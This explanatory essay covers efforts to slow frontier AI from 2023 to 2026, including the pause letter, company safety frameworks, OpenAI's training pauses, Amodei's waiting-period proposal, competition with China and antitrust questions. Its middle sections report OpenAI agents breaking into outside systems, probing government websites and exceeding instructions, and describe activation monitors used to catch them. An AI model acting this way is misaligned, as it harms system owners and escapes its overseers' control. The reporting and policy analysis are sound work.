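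Altman was teasing a critic and had an interest in suggesting that warnings backfire. But his claims about DeepMind's funding match Hagey's account, and he was well placed to know why he started OpenAI. Yudkowsky himself has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

Warnings about AI influenced a few people who later became very important in the field, but there is less evidence that they attracted most of the investment. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. Google's leaders had heard warnings about AI for years, but they reorganised the company's research only when ChatGPT threatened its business.

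Some later warnings did encourage investment. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published an essay predicting AGI by about 2027. He warned that people might lose control of it and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He then started a fund to invest in companies likely to profit from AI, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. In November 2024 the US congressional commission on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. No one has shown that the essay caused this recommendation, and many officials wanted to compete with China anyway. Worried governments also funded safety work. Britain's £100 million AI taskforce of 2023 became the institute that now tests models for dangerous abilities.

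Concern about safety also attracts staff to AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A recruit like him adds to the industry's workforce, but an engineer who picks Anthropic over Google mainly shifts skills from one rival to another, which may change who leads without speeding up the field. No one has counted how many of Anthropic's employees would otherwise have stayed out of AI companies.

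### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make the whole industry safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they must improve their own practices to compete for staff. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

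One public example fits his account. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But governments were also asking companies for such policies then, so Anthropic's policy was not the only pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the same essay, he argues that AI companies now need to slow down.

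A company can speed up a rival even while holding back its own product, as Anthropic did with its first chatbot. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but delayed it to address safety concerns. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then and would probably have released a chatbot soon anyway, so the rumour may have brought the boom forward by only a few months.

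The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages rivals to adopt its safety practices but also to build superintelligence faster. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so the safety gains don't make up for the added speed. He likes the effect on recruitment but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to help them get the job, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

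Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic does not have to lead. Amodei agrees that Anthropic could still drive a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. If Anthropic would lose only a little influence by staying a few months behind, its lead is hard to justify on safety grounds. Amodei has not said how much influence it would lose. His evidence from recruitment doesn't establish this either, because candidates may choose Anthropic for its safety practices whether or not it has the best model.

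## Attempts to slow AI on safety grounds, 2023 to 2026

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Musk and Tallinn, who had both helped to start leading AI labs. Tallinn had also co-founded the institute, a non-profit. The signatories wanted the labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

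### The six months after the letter

No major lab announced a pause. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. On September 25, three days after the six months ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

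Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months. That would probably have been true without the letter, because OpenAI's rivals were still trying to match GPT-4, and OpenAI itself had taken about seven months to release GPT-4 after training it.

Amodei did not support a pause at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he could not see how researchers would have used the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models have so many relevant flaws and abilities that researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

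His argument is convincing for research on groups of AI agents, which hardly existed in 2023. It is less convincing for safety research in general, since he had helped to develop training with human feedback in 2017 using a simulated robot far simpler than GPT-4. The signatories also wanted time for governments to write rules and set up regulators, which governments could have begun doing without more advanced models to study.

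### How a company's own rules can delay a model

From late 2023, leading AI companies adopted safety frameworks. One of these, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of senior staff advises OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

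Companies can change these policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their caution depend partly on what less careful competitors do. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

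The longest well-documented delay was the six months OpenAI spent working on GPT-4 before releasing it. Only part of that work concerned safety, and it predated all of these frameworks. Later delays were shorter. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models for further safety tests, and they came out about three weeks later than planned. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a safer version in June.

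On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The company promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The delay to customers was short, and by September 11 GPT-6 Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

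### From OpenAI's first pause to the White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide arrangement to slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that the company offered few details beyond a loose comparison with nuclear missile treaties. The idea became more urgent that summer, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

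On August 18 OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while engineers made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and researchers were checking smaller models first. OpenAI had also stopped research tasks in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and was restarting those tasks one at a time.

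The company also expanded its monitoring. Automatic detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which investigate. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

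Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that companies would continue to train models and that progress would "still seem fast".

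Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the call to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Musk's company rents a great deal of data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had discovered a research model with limited internet access. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company's agents had also exceeded their instructions, in some cases by probing government websites. OpenAI ended the pause on October 1. By then it had tightened security and cut off internet access while training frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

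During this pause OpenAI also postponed releasing an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The update was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within its instructions. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but conceded that nobody can yet make the case for an AI system's safety as rigorously as those industries do for theirs.

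On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The signatories agreed that companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing problems.

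The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Its controls could delay a particular model if an auditor found a problem, but the signatories did not agree to limit the pace of development. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Trump also backed building more data centres, which would give the companies more compute.

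### The waiting period in Amodei's second essay

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress for a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), they would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

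Amodei's main idea for a speed limit is a waiting period, during which a company must not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days, as an experiment that it may extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors.

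A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research runs at speed $a$ with the old model and speed $b$ with the new one, a wait of $W$ days costs

$$W\left(1-\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

days of progress at the new speed. The result depends mainly on how much better the new model is at research:

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
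|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI. That speedup came from all of Anthropic's AI tools together, and each new model probably adds much less, so a 14-day wait may currently delay the company by only a few days.

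The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, closer to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

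The waiting period makes more sense as protection against a runaway process. Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation of AI takes half as long to build as the last, starting at 90 days, and that work on each one can't start until the previous one is available. The seventh to tenth generations would then take less than three days in total. With a 14-day wait after each one, they would take about 59 days, giving people some time to notice a problem and intervene. A short wait could therefore matter later even if it has little effect now.

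Anthropic's other measures may be slowing it more now. It postponed pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January or later. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and delayed making one model fully available to its own staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities research to safety and security, and over 100 more, including several senior research leaders, were moving in late November. Amodei says the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

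Anthropic's CEO calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up almost half its lead. But the company announced its original schedule and the delay together, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it would otherwise have kept to its November schedule.

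### Whether AI has slowed yet

The delays of 2026 were short compared with the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted:

| What the company held back | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, summer 2026 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra, from August 7 | 5 weeks at most |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 | 11 days |
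| Anthropic: pretraining of its next generation, from November | at least 6 weeks |

Adding these figures together would exaggerate the slowdown, because some overlap and each applies to one company's work. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but its new monitoring may slow it more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, it could therefore do only $1/1.2$, or 83%, as much work with those models. Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of two months of that work, although much of OpenAI's other computing needs no such monitoring.

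Release dates do not show a clear slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between 9 and 13 weeks after the first GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, GPT-5.1 came 14 weeks after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later. The 2026 gap falls within that range, even though it includes a training pause and a postponed update. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12.

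Independent tests do not show a slowdown either. On November 17 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the two companies that had called most prominently for a slowdown were still producing the leading models. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests acceleration, but it describes AI's effect on research rather than a change since September. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini models.

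It is too early to conclude that the measures had no effect. Two or three months of releases are too few to reveal a modest change in a trend, and before Amodei's first essay companies had already trained much of what they released in the autumn. A delay to pretraining in November 2026 will affect customers only when that model would otherwise have been ready, probably well into 2027. If AI research was speeding up as much as METR's result suggests, progress at an unchanged pace might mean that the pauses had held it back. But so far, the companies' descriptions of their own delays are almost the only evidence that AI has slowed.

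### Whether rivals would catch up

Critics of a slowdown often argue that China would take the lead. If rivals keep their speed, each month the leader delays shortens its lead by a month. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have usually trailed closed ones by four to seven months in 2026, so America could not delay for a year by itself and stay ahead.

However, rivals that learn from a leader's models would also slow down if the leader did. If a share $d$ of a rival's progress depends on the leader's, a delay of $D$ months shortens the leader's lead by only $D(1-d)$ months. With a seven-month lead, American companies could delay for 12 months without falling behind if at least 42% of their rivals' progress depended on theirs. American officials who call distillation the main reason for China's recent gains should worry less about a pause than people who credit Chinese engineering.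 Nobody has measured $d$, and a rival might find new methods once it could no longer copy.

Amodei's reply concerns chips, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on them. In a policy paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

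The estimate that Nvidia's capacity will be 25 times Huawei's in 2026 makes the American lead look safer than it is, because Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes the small gap partly to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Better enforcement could lengthen the lead, but it would need to do so before a long slowdown, because a lead of a few months leaves little room for mistakes.

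An agreement with China would reduce the need for a large lead. In September the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not restrict what either country trains. A treaty limiting training would require a way to check compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is a serious problem.

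The same objection has more support when applied to competition between American companies, because their leads over each other are short and most have access to plenty of advanced chips. This explains why Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause alone, and why Amodei wants a law that applies to every company. His voluntary measures are small enough that Anthropic can probably keep its position even if no other company copies them.

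### Chips that pile up during a pause

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause in training. The largest models' training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so after a pause of $t$ years, a company might have $5^t$ times as much compute as when it stopped. That is 6% more after two weeks, 20% more after six weeks and 2.2 times as much after six months. Developers could then use all of it at once, and AI would improve in one large jump instead of several smaller steps.

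If capability depended only on compute, a six-month pause would have almost no lasting effect. The first model trained afterwards would be as powerful as the one companies would have trained by then anyway. It might also be more dangerous, because researchers would not have had the chance to discover its faults in slightly weaker models first.

But developers also need time to run experiments, collect data and learn from each generation of models, and a pause interrupts that work. More chips let them run more experiments at once, but can't make up for all the steps that must happen in order. In Gan's model, holding back research still delayed progress, but only modestly, which supports a middle position.

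OpenAI was already short of computing for its customers in September, so during a pause it could use the chips freed from training new models to serve subscribers. That makes a pause cheaper for the company. Safety researchers can also use some of the spare chips. However, the extra revenue from subscribers could pay for even more chips later.

The objection is stronger against the 2023 letter than against slowing down now. Chips saved up in 2023 would have shortened the later period when, by Amodei's argument, safety researchers could learn most. His waiting period would not prevent a jump either, because a company could still spend all its accumulated compute on its next model. A gradually rising limit on training compute would address the problem more directly, but governments would have to monitor large data centres and adjust the limit as methods became more efficient.

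### Whether the calls serve the companies

Some critics think that AI executives ask for a slowdown to protect their own businesses. On the day of Amodei's first essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Axios reported the next day, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, had also challenged the executives. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had a different suspicion about Anthropic's June proposal, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

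The companies do have something to gain from these measures. Rules that are expensive to follow hurt small developers more than large ones, and tighter chip controls would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A general slowdown would also let the current leaders earn money from their existing models for longer. When Altman raised with his staff the possibility of a coordinated pause, OpenAI lacked the computing power to accept every customer who wanted its most expensive plan.

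Anthropic's proposals to Congress were also less strict than its warnings might suggest. A draft that Politico obtained in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Most models, including most of Anthropic's, would fall below that threshold. Most small developers would also be unaffected, which weakens the theory that Anthropic wants to regulate them out of business.

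Other parts of Amodei's plan would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best new model, because it would gain the most from using that model immediately. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause. A company that only wanted convenient regulation would probably ask for one national standard and protection from lawsuits.

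Investors did not seem to expect the delay to do Anthropic serious harm. The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes.

Executives' motives help predict whether they will keep their promises, but have no bearing on whether the danger is real. Critics can test their suspicions by watching whether a company keeps a safety measure once it becomes expensive. Anthropic's record is mixed by that standard. It postponed a new generation of models, but it dropped its earlier promise to pause and chose a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it recommended for everyone.

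### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A promise by several AI companies to improve their models more slowly could count as such an agreement.

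The plaintiffs need evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because each may have had its own reasons. Altman's public statement that he agreed with Amodei is therefore weak evidence without some sign that the companies made promises to each other. OpenAI paused training after its own security failures, and Anthropic says it delayed pretraining on its own initiative.

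A real agreement on pace would be much harder to defend, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

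Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do. Such guidance could protect companies that share security warnings or agree on testing methods, but would probably not cover a mutual promise to train models more slowly.

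Governments have better ways to solve the antitrust problem. If Congress required every company to observe a waiting period, each would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its competitors. The Defense Production Act also lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The White House accord included a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards, but Mascellino's account mentions no antitrust protection.
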